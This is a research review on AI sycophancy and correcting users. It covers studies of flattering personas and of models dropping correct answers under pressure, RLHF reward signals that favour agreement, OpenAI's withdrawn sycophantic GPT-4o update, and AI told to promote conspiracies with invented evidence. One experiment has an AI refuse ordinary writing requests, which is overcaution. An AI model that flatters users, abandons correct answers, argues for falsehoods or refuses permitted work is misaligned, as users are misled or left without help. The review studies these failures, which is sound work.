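Li and colleagues coded refusals by recent models and found that 90% were explicit and none were hedged. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%. The models offered an alternative in 55% of refusals and supplied one in 39%.

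A user is unlikely to miss a refusal like that, which would be an advantage in a correction. The reasons are more worrying, since about 70% of the refusals appealed to ethics, harm or the law, and 23% gave no reason. Moral reasons may suit the harmful requests in that test, but the manager has made an honest mistake. Telling the manager "It would be irresponsible to spread this" would accuse them of irresponsibility and leave out the fact about viruses that might change their mind. Li and colleagues studied only what the models wrote, so the effect of moral reasons on users is still a guess.

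In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) had an AI refuse ordinary requests from 22 creative writers, such as outlining a story, and interviewed the writers about their reactions. In each refusal, the AI explained what an AI lacks compared with a human writer, argued that asking an AI was inappropriate, and suggested three other activities and their benefits.

The writers generally wanted both the explanation and the alternatives but disagreed about what made a good explanation. Those who saw the AI as a tool preferred the factual reason and heard the other reason as "scolding", while others thought it showed that the AI cared. Some accepted a refusal to invent a plot but not a refusal to fix grammar, and one said a refusal would spoil their enjoyment when they already knew what they wanted. Some wouldn't consider the content if the tone was wrong.

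One writer decided not to ask for feedback on a story about a real religion because the refusal made them think the AI might mislead them. That is close to what a good correction should do, but it also shows that a plausible reason can persuade a writer even when the AI is able to do the work, since the same AI had answered the writers' requests normally earlier in the session. Every refusal included all three parts, so the study can't show how writers would have reacted to a bare "no", and Qin and colleagues didn't follow the writers to see whether they tried the alternatives.

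### Filling the gap a correction leaves

The best evidence for offering a replacement comes from memory experiments on false information. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical one, in which people read a news story about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in the water. The story first blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals, then reports that there was no evidence against the company. Many readers still say afterward that the company should take responsibility.

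People often keep relying on false information after it has been retracted, and this can happen even when they remember the retraction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given* explains that a retraction usually reduces this reliance, but often leaves it higher than among people who never read the false information. The effect therefore doesn't mean that the correction backfired.

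One explanation is that people build a mental model of what happened, and a retraction alone leaves a gap in it. If readers learn only that the company didn't kill the fish, they no longer have a cause for the deaths. According to *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, readers seem to prefer a story with a discredited cause to one with no cause. Another cause, such as a virus among the fish, would fill the gap.

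In the original experiments by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people relied on the false information just as much when the correction came immediately as when it came later, after they had more time to build on it. Giving them a different cause for the event reduced the false information's influence. Later meta-analyses also found that alternatives help, though they rarely remove this continued influence completely. Warnings are less effective. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that telling people about the effect in advance reduced it, and that a vague reminder that news isn't always checked reduced it less.

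These experiments use invented events that participants have just read about, and the replacement is another cause of the same event. But the manager's belief is general and may be years old. A reason why the belief is false also isn't necessarily a replacement for it. "A virus causes flu" explains why antibiotics can't work, but not why the manager felt better after taking them last winter. A replacement would add that flu usually clears up by itself, so people who take antibiotics recover and credit the pills.

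### A fuller correction to the flu email

Putting these parts together, the assistant might write: "Antibiotics don't work on flu, because a virus causes it. People often feel better after taking them, but flu usually clears up by itself. I've left that line out and added advice to rest and stay at home."

The first sentence identifies the mistake and gives a factual reason without moral judgement. The second replaces the explanation the manager may have been relying on. The third gives most of what the manager asked for and states what is missing. No experiment seems to have compared a correction like this with a bare "that's wrong", so the argument for it depends on combining results from quite different settings.

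The second sentence is probably the one to drop if the manager has never taken antibiotics for flu, since it then answers a question the manager didn't have. The third is risky if the manager's whole purpose was to send staff to the doctor for antibiotics, because there is then no harmless part to keep and the assistant has to guess what the manager wanted, perhaps fewer people off sick. A bad guess can be more irritating than a plain correction. One of the creative writers, for example, asked for three story outlines and got a suggestion to visit a café.

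## Experiments that compare users' approval with what they did

If the assistant corrects the flu email, the manager might send a better email but rate the assistant lower. To find out whether approval and benefit diverge like this, researchers have to measure both what people think of an assistant and what they believe, decide or produce after using it.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than anything else they expected of AI. Naveed and Fain then tested whether people's ratings of an actual assistant reflected that expectation.

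### Four versions of one assistant

Naveed and Fain made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, by changing its instructions. They call these versions personas:

- The objective persona had to put accuracy first, point out mistakes directly and respectfully, skip unnecessary praise, and keep to its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change.
- The baseline persona had no extra instructions.
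- The soft-sycophantic persona had to be warm, agree first, and raise any concerns gently.
- The hard-sycophantic persona had to agree with the user, never say the user was wrong, and back down if challenged.

They first ran the personas through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, with no human users involved.

| Benchmark result | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
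| Correct on general knowledge questions | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Correct after a simulated user kept pressing for another answer | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Accepted the user's framing without question | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Told both parties to the same conflict that they were not at fault | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Gave more positive feedback on a piece of work after the user said "I really like" it | 65.2% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 90.4% |

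The first row shows that all four personas had about the same knowledge, so the differences in the second row come from how often each one gave up a correct answer. The last row leaves out ties, so 50% would mean that the user's remark made no difference. On that measure, the ordinary model was at least as sycophantic as the versions instructed to flatter.

The instructions nearly guaranteed the large gap between 81.9% and 8.7%. Naveed and Fain told the objective persona that repeating a claim more forcefully is not new evidence, and told the hard-sycophantic persona to assume that the user knows better. The simulated user also pushed for wrong answers, so the test rewarded stubbornness and doesn't show whether the objective persona would give way to a user who was right.

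### What users thought, and what they wrote

For the opinion study, Naveed and Fain randomly assigned each of 200 people in the United States to one of the personas. Each person discussed three proposals with it: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day workweek, and a ban on single-use plastics. Before and after the discussion, they rated their agreement with each proposal and their confidence. Afterwards, they rated the AI on five-point scales.

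The objective persona scored lower than the baseline on respect (by 0.78 points), satisfaction (0.64) and trust (0.52). It also scored about 0.5 to 0.8 points below both sycophantic personas on respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction score was still 3.76, on a scale where 3 is neutral.

Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures. If people simply rewarded agreement, the hard-sycophantic persona should have scored highest. The baseline may already have been agreeable enough, and its average satisfaction of 4.41 out of 5 left little room for a higher score.

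People changed their opinion ratings in 36% to 39% of discussions with each persona, but the direction of the changes differed between personas. Compared with the baseline, the objective persona moved people 0.36 points towards disagreeing with the proposals. Pushback would have this effect if most participants had started out in favour. People also lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the baseline, although the evidence for a difference between the personas became borderline after correction for multiple tests. They lost confidence in 9.7% of discussions with the hard-sycophantic persona, so disagreement can't be the only thing that makes people less sure.

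In the writing study, 198 other people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote a first draft alone, got feedback from their persona at least twice, and did all the rewriting themselves. Another AI model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which persona had given the feedback.

| Change from first to final draft | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
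|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in score | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Average number of words added | 14.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 |

People who had the objective persona added significantly more words than those who had the soft-sycophantic one, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. The study could have missed a useful difference. After adjustment for the first draft, the objective group's final score could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.13 points below the baseline group's to 0.18 above it, and 0.18 is more than half of the baseline group's gain. Most participants also rated their English as advanced, so they may have had little to fix in an email complaining about headphones.

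### Why this isn't a preference for false answers

These results do not show that users prefer an assistant that tells them falsehoods, because nobody rated an accurate answer against an inaccurate one. The accuracy figures come from benchmarks, the approval ratings from the opinion study, and the writing scores from a third task with different people. The three proposals also have no correct answer, so the objective persona was not correcting a mistake when it disagreed with someone about the four-day week.

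Tone also complicates the comparison, because the objective persona's instructions discouraged praise while the soft-sycophantic persona's demanded warmth. A brisk manner could lower the score on the question about whether the AI had treated the participant's viewpoint respectfully, even where the AI and the participant agreed. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of agreement.

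Other research suggests that people react differently to different kinds of agreeableness. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and another person and rate the chatbot. Readers thought better of chatbots that seemed excited to talk and worse of ones that seemed desperate to please. Their reactions to uncritical agreement were mixed. Onlookers may be harder to flatter than the person in the conversation, but the results fit Sun and Wang's finding that compliments and agreement together can look insincere.

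Manner and accuracy may be hard to separate in real products too. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), researchers adapted five major models to sound friendlier. Most models will confirm that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer one might reply that it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". A company that makes its model warmer so that corrections are more pleasant could therefore find that the model corrects users less often.

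### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured approval and its consequences in the same people. Their three experiments included 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the original poster to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. They read a reply that either approved of the behaviour or criticised it. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds.

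The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after approval than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
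| Likelihood of coming back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Writing a message is closer to acting on the feedback than giving a rating is, though nobody had to send the message.

In the conversations about real conflicts, one AI was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the article (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Because the experiments had no neutral version, they can't show how much of the difference came from approval making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them doubt themselves.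 Cheng and colleagues report that readers often took neutral replies as approval.

It is also uncertain who deserved the criticism. The forum's verdict gives some reason to think an apology was due in the imagined conflicts. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous disputes when they studied real conflicts, and the critical AI condemned people whatever they had done. Some of those who were less willing to apologise afterwards may not have owed an apology.

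The first experiment helps with the problem of tone because it also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Style made no significant difference to whether people thought they were in the right, whether they would make amends, or how they rated the reply's quality. Replies that approved of the user's behaviour got higher quality ratings regardless of style. This is better evidence than Naveed and Fain's that disagreement itself lowers users' approval of an assistant, although hearing that you behaved badly towards a friend probably hurts more than hearing that antibiotics don't work on flu.

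Even so, approval raised the quality rating only modestly, by about 9% in the conversations about real conflicts. This implies that the AI that condemned people still averaged roughly 5 out of 7.

Approval also did not match influence in the second experiment, which varied whether people thought a human or an AI had written the reply. They rated supposedly human replies 0.64 points higher for quality and trusted the writer's morals 1.09 points more. But labelling a reply as AI-written did not significantly reduce its effect on their judgement.

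### Political conversations

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that validated their view, some with a version that questioned it, and some with the ordinary model. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

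Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that people who talked to the validating version became 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain than the control group, while those who talked to the challenging version became 2.28 points less extreme. These are small shifts after a single short conversation. The ordinary GPT-4o did not make people significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

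The difference in approval was more consistent. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to talk to them when they could. They also saw them as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. That is a problem for correction, because DiGiuseppe and Robison found that suspicion of political bias makes an AI's arguments less persuasive.

The third experiment, which used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, is the most useful for designing corrections. Rathje and colleagues separated facts from validation by having some chatbots supply facts while others only agreed or disagreed. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up with more extreme views than those who talked to the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. People's enjoyment, however, depended mainly on validation.

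So people enjoyed one part of the conversation and changed their opinions because of another. This gives some support to complimenting the manager while correcting the facts, but the experiment didn't test that combination, since each chatbot either validated people or challenged them. It also didn't measure who was right, and a less extreme view of abortion or gun control is not necessarily more accurate.

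*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covered a larger range of decisions and reported a more reassuring result. It examined whether talking to an AI widened the gap between people who had initially leaned towards opposite choices. According to a summary reproduced by Human Progress, the experiment involved 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. The AI was sycophantic by the researchers' measures, as it flattered people and mostly offered considerations that supported what they were already inclined to do. Yet on average people moved away from their initial leanings, which most of the experts surveyed had not predicted.

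Even lopsided advice may include a few points that the person hadn't considered, which could explain the result. People didn't necessarily make better decisions, because a first inclination is sometimes right. But the result does show that researchers can't infer harm from a flattering transcript and have to look at what people chose.

### A task with right answers

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) used a task with known correct answers, which these conversations lacked. The researchers asked 24 undergraduates who knew some machine learning to repair two faulty programs that train a model to make predictions. Each program contained four planted mistakes, such as leaving the model free to memorise its training data. Every student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, with 10 to 15 minutes per program.

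Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before either one replied, another model with access to the solutions identified any misconceptions in the student's message. The less sycophantic chatbot then corrected them, while the highly sycophantic one supported them. The two did about equally well on questions that contained no misconceptions.

| | Less sycophantic | Highly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible improvement that students achieved | 49% | 5% |
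| Share of the work in which students followed unhelpful advice | 3% | 47% |

On this scale, 0% is the program as the students received it and 100% is the program with all four mistakes fixed. On average, students who used the highly sycophantic chatbot did not score significantly above 0%. The difference of about 45 points was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but its true size is uncertain because results varied widely among students.

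The students also rated their confidence in 12 statements about each program, before and after using the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot made them less confident in their wrong beliefs, but the highly sycophantic one did not. The harm seemed smaller among students who used AI often. If the researchers coded frequent and infrequent users in the usual way, sycophancy lowered infrequent users' scores by about 22 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and frequent users' scores by about 4. With 24 students, this is only weak evidence that experience with AI helps.

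Despite this, the students did not rate the two chatbots significantly differently for helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment. When asked to compare them, 17 of the 24 students described no difference related to sycophancy, and 12 of those noticed no difference at all. Some blamed themselves, including one who thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions.

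Students did notice some of the benefit of the less sycophantic chatbot, however. They thought it had offered them more alternative ideas and that their program had improved more with it, but they didn't give the chatbot credit for this. The experiment was also too small to detect modest differences in ratings, so it is weak evidence that users value the two kinds of chatbot equally.

The less sycophantic chatbot used the answer key to identify students' mistakes, an advantage an ordinary assistant wouldn't have. The researchers also asked the students to write down their theories first, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more to agree with. The 45-point gap therefore probably exaggerates how much sycophancy harms people in everyday programming.

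One student told the less sycophantic chatbot that a program wasn't overfitting, meaning that it hadn't memorised its training data. The chatbot correctly disagreed. The student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable, because "overfitting may not be the problem but [the chatbot] said it was".

### When approval and benefit diverge

Approval seems most misleading when users are wrong and can't see it at the time of the rating. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the advice before an apology could have repaired a friendship. Bo and colleagues' students could see how well their program performed, but as novices they couldn't easily tell whether the chatbot had caused a bad result.

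When the user is right, agreement is both pleasant and accurate, so approval and benefit don't conflict. But approval can also fall without any benefit to the user. Naveed and Fain's objective persona did not measurably improve the emails of people who wrote about headphones, though it may have annoyed them as much as it annoyed those who debated plastics.

The manager's approval of the flu email would be misleading. The manager believes the false claim, so an email that repeats it looks like good work. The manager may not discover the mistake later either, because staff who take antibiotics for flu usually get better anyway. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings would reward it for writing the false email.

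### Do people come to value correction?

A single conversation may be too short for people to learn which assistant serves them better. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including a three-week study with a sample representative of the US population. Over the three weeks, participants did not seem to tire of flattery. They became almost as likely to take personal problems to the sycophantic AI as to close friends and family, and reported less satisfaction with their real social lives.

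When participants could choose between response styles, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. This suggests that people can tell comfort from good advice, at least when researchers ask about each separately instead of using a single satisfaction score that combines them.

No published study seems to have tested whether people who use a more critical assistant for months come to prefer it. Results from three weeks of personal advice may also not apply to office work. Someone who is upset about a friend may reasonably want sympathy first, whereas a manager may care more about not sending false medical advice to the whole staff than about feeling understood. But the manager would have to learn of the mistake before crediting the assistant with catching it.

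## Ratings and conversation logs from deployed assistants

Companies that run assistants can collect ratings from far more people than an experiment could recruit. ChatGPT, for example, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which users can press before they know whether an answer was good. OpenAI has used these ratings in training, so one user's dislike of being corrected can change how the assistant answers other users.

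### How a thumbs-up becomes a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. It first trains a model on examples of ideal answers, then improves it by reinforcement learning, which works roughly like this:

1. The model receives a request and writes answers to it.
2. The training system gives each answer a score, called a reward. The reward combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.
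3. The system adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring answers and less likely to write low-scoring ones.

People can't rate every answer an assistant produces during training, so companies commonly train a separate reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. If the reward model is trained on user ratings, and users press thumbs-down more often when they are corrected, it can learn to score corrections lower, including ones that other users would have welcomed.

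In this made-up example, 100 managers ask for the flu email and get the false version they wanted. Another 100 get a version that leaves out the false line about antibiotics, with a note explaining why. Everyone rates the answer immediately. Over the next week, the company doctor spots some of the false emails and makes the managers who sent them send a retraction. Everyone then rates the answer again.

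| Thumbs-up per 100 managers | False email | Corrected email |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 80 | 60 |
| A week later | 50 | 75 |
| Reward with equal weight on both ratings | 65 | 67.5 |
| Reward with 60% of the weight on the immediate rating | 68 | 66 |

A reward based only on the immediate rating is 20 points higher for the false email than for the corrected one, although the corrected email leaves managers happier a week later. If the immediate and week-later ratings have equal weight, the corrected email scores slightly higher, but moving a tenth of the weight to the immediate rating puts the false email ahead.

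Training can also turn a modest difference in ratings into a large difference in behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in which training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × the difference in reward), where β measures how hard training pushes towards higher rewards.

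If the difference in immediate reward is 0.2 and β is 10, training multiplies the odds of the false email by e², or about 7.4. A model that started out writing the two emails equally often then writes the false one 88% of the time, even though 60% of managers liked the correction. A model that started out writing the false email only 1% of the time would write it about 7% of the time after the same training. This kind of training therefore adds far fewer false emails when the model rarely goes along with mistakes to begin with.

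### What preference data show

As early as 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people tended to prefer answers that matched their views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and selecting answers that the reward models scored highly sometimes led to less truthful answers.

In later work, Shapira and colleagues tested reward models on prompts in which a user conveyed a false belief. The models scored agreement above correction on about 30–40% of these prompts. Correction scored higher on most prompts, so ratings do not always penalise it. But when training optimises strongly for reward, a few agreeable answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh many corrections with good ones.

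Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. It is hard to know when to apply this penalty, because applying it to every request would also discourage the assistant from agreeing with users who are right.

Ratings may not be the only reason models drop answers when users object. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Versions trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with further training did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these further-trained versions gave up answers they held firmly as often as ones they held loosely.

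That further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of ratings. It still matters for corrections, because an assistant may write the false email after all if the manager replies, "No, antibiotics worked for me last winter."

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

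The company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. This resembles the last two rows of the table, where a small change in weights reverses which email wins. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account includes no results from a version trained without the new signal. The ratings are therefore a plausible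 cause, but nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI ran an A/B test comparing measures such as ratings and usage, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

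User approval helped shape the model and then served as evidence that the model was good. If users like being agreed with, a test of what they like won't show that the model agrees too much.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. In the fuller account a few days later, it announced changes to its release process:

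- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good.
- It was adding tests for sycophancy to the checks before release.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

These were plans announced within days of the rollback, so they don't show how well the new process works. Blocking a release despite good ratings most directly addresses what went wrong. Measuring long-term satisfaction would help only if users eventually discover their mistakes or tire of flattery, and participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study didn't seem to tire of it in three weeks.

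### Friction in 250,000 conversations

Unlike a thumbs-up, conversation logs record what users do next. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had an AI model label the conversations and gave the researchers only totals for groups of similar conversations.

Friction, meaning anything that slowed users' progress towards their goal, occurred in 49.7% of conversations. The user and the AI both contributed in 42.0% of these, typically because the user made an unclear request and the AI misread it. The AI alone caused the friction in 38.6%, and the user alone in 19.4%.

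Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of conversations with friction. Mostly they supplied missing information, corrected the AI's output or reworded their request. Others changed the subject, told the AI to fix it, or used urgency and emotional pressure to get past a refusal.

This is encouraging about how people handle difficulty, but it doesn't measure how they receive corrections. Friction would probably include both a correction such as "Antibiotics don't work on flu" and a link that Claude couldn't open. The researchers' categories include users who accept a correction from the AI, but the researchers don't report how often corrected users did so.

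The most relevant figures are for users correcting the AI, rather than the reverse. When users challenged the AI's reasoning, the friction led to clarification, learning or a better result in 81.5% of conversations. When they corrected a factual error, the figure was 76.8%. Rewording a request worked less well.

The 81.5% could include some bad outcomes. If the manager insists that antibiotics cure flu and the assistant gives in, the conversation ends smoothly with a finished email, and a model classifying the transcript might label it productive. Yao and colleagues didn't report on Claude, so such cases may be rare, but the totals don't measure how often they occur.

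The labels are also uncertain. The researchers compared the labelling model with human judgements on ten conversations per question, taken from a different public dataset. It matched those judgements 56% of the time at first, and the researchers rewrote its instructions until it matched on all ten for each question. They couldn't check its labels on the Claude conversations because they never saw those conversations.

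### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Fact-checks on the social network X are public, so researchers can study them without a company's help. Users can reply to a post, tag Grok (xAI's assistant) or the account of the AI search company Perplexity, and ask a question such as "is this true?" The AI answers in the same thread.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests from February to September 2025, which made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots they studied. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) used a smaller sample in several languages and classed 17.8% of requests to Grok as attempts to verify something. The shares differ partly because the researchers defined and sampled requests differently.

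When someone doubts a post and asks Grok about it, Grok corrects the person who wrote the post if it calls the post false, and the person who asked if it calls the post true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, found that the two outcomes are about equally common. Among 19,042 posts that Grok judged true or false in early 2026, it judged 51.4% true.

Some of the people asking Grok were not in doubt. An AI model that sorted the requests labelled 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question, and these were often meant to mock the poster. Someone who tags Grok to embarrass an opponent wants support and may not care about the evidence.

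Grok's answers often gave little evidence. Only 30.4% named a source or included a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. In Costello and colleagues' trials, specific evidence was what reduced false beliefs, so the results of those long, detailed dialogues may not carry over to short replies on X.

### Partisan differences in who asks and who accepts

Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked about posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

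When both bots had rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called it true and the other false. Professional fact-checkers often disagree too. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings on X matched theirs 54.5% of the time, while fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren cite an updated version with 188 posts, in which Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers about as often (57.9%) as they agreed with one another (59.3%).

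Logs don't record whether users believed the answers they got, so Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

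*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), by contrast, reports that a chatbot reduced people's trust in false headlines equally well whether or not they thought it shared their politics. The results may differ because people react to what they know about a particular product and its owner. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning was also about a particular product, ChatGPT. The two newer experiments differ in other ways, though, so this is only a guess.

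### How people react to Grok in public

In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok and found that people often asked it to settle political arguments. Grok's posts received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than human replies in the same thread. The smaller number of replies might mean that Grok's answers had settled the matter, that people weren't interested in them, or that people saw no point in arguing with software.

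People who call on Grok when they object to a false post may face fewer personal attacks. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 human-written corrections with 50 that involved Grok. Within a day, 36 of the human-written corrections had drawn at least one personal attack, such as an insult, while none of those involving Grok had.

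That difference is too large to be chance, but the two groups weren't alike. The Grok group included people who had only asked whether a claim was true, which is less provocative than calling it false. Caramancion also included only corrections that had received a reply. Grok's own answer could count as that reply, so some people in the Grok group may have had no human replies, hostile or not.

Ratings don't have to come from the person being corrected. In Community Notes, another system on X, volunteers write notes about misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) had an AI write such notes for three months. Raters with differing political views rated its notes more favourably than human-written ones. Most raters hadn't made the mistake being corrected, so they had no pride at stake. For the flu email,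 this would be like asking the company doctor, instead of the manager, to rate the correction.

However, only 3.3% of the posts that Wack and Warren studied had a visible note, and Grok gave about thirty answers for every post that had one. Grok may also be reducing the number of notes. Indicator's *Grok is this true* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch than earlier trends predicted. Other changes on X in those months could also explain the fall.

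### What logs can't show

Nobody randomly assigns corrections in ordinary use. An assistant may correct people more often when the task is difficult or the stakes are high, and those conversations differ in other ways. In the Claude data, high-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns and trivial ones 6.5. If corrected users talk for longer, the correction may have interested them, they may be disputing it, or they may have had a harder problem.

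Silence is just as hard to interpret. Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of users called on Grok only once. Some may have disliked the answer, some may have got what they needed, and others probably used Grok again in conversations that the sample missed. A manager who stops replying after a correction may have accepted it, or may be typing the antibiotics line back into the email. Shao and colleagues note that they can't see when users leave a chat and start again elsewhere, or edit the AI's text afterwards.

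Users who resent being corrected can also raise an assistant's ratings by leaving. Suppose 800 of an assistant's 1,000 users don't mind correction and give 80% of its answers a thumbs-up, while the other 200 resent it and approve of only 40%. If everyone rates equally often, the overall approval rate is 72%. If the 200 leave, it rises to 80%, although nobody has changed their mind. An assistant that never corrected anyone might keep all 1,000 users but leave their false beliefs in place.

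A company can solve part of this problem with an A/B test that randomly assigns users to assistants that correct them more or less often, provided it also counts the users who leave. But OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update, which measured what users liked and how they used the model, favoured the version the company later had to withdraw.

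## Experiments with AI that argues for falsehoods or corrects wrongly

In most trials of AI correction, the AI was right. A fact-checker found no false claims in a sample of the AI's arguments from the 2024 conspiracy trial. But an assistant can also correct people mistakenly, by telling someone who is right that they are wrong or by supporting a true conclusion with false reasons. For example, if a manager writes that antibiotics don't cure flu, the assistant might insist that they do.

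Some researchers have told AI models to argue for falsehoods, to see how persuasive false arguments can be. Others have tested wrong advice of the kind an assistant might give by mistake. The difference matters for prevention because telling a model to be truthful can restrain it when it has the right answer available, but not when it has the facts wrong.

### Arguing both sides of a conspiracy theory

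*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100 took part. The researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false. In every experiment except Study 3, they also allowed the AI to invent evidence.

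Choosing unsure people made the comparison fairer. Committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides their beliefs, and someone who already rates a theory at 95 cannot raise that rating much.

| | Study 1: modified GPT-4o | Study 2: ordinary GPT-4o | Study 3: ordinary GPT-4o, told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 | 818 |
| Rise in belief when the AI promoted the theory (points) | 13.6 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
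| Fall in belief when the AI debunked it (points) | 12.1 | 12.9 | 11.0 |
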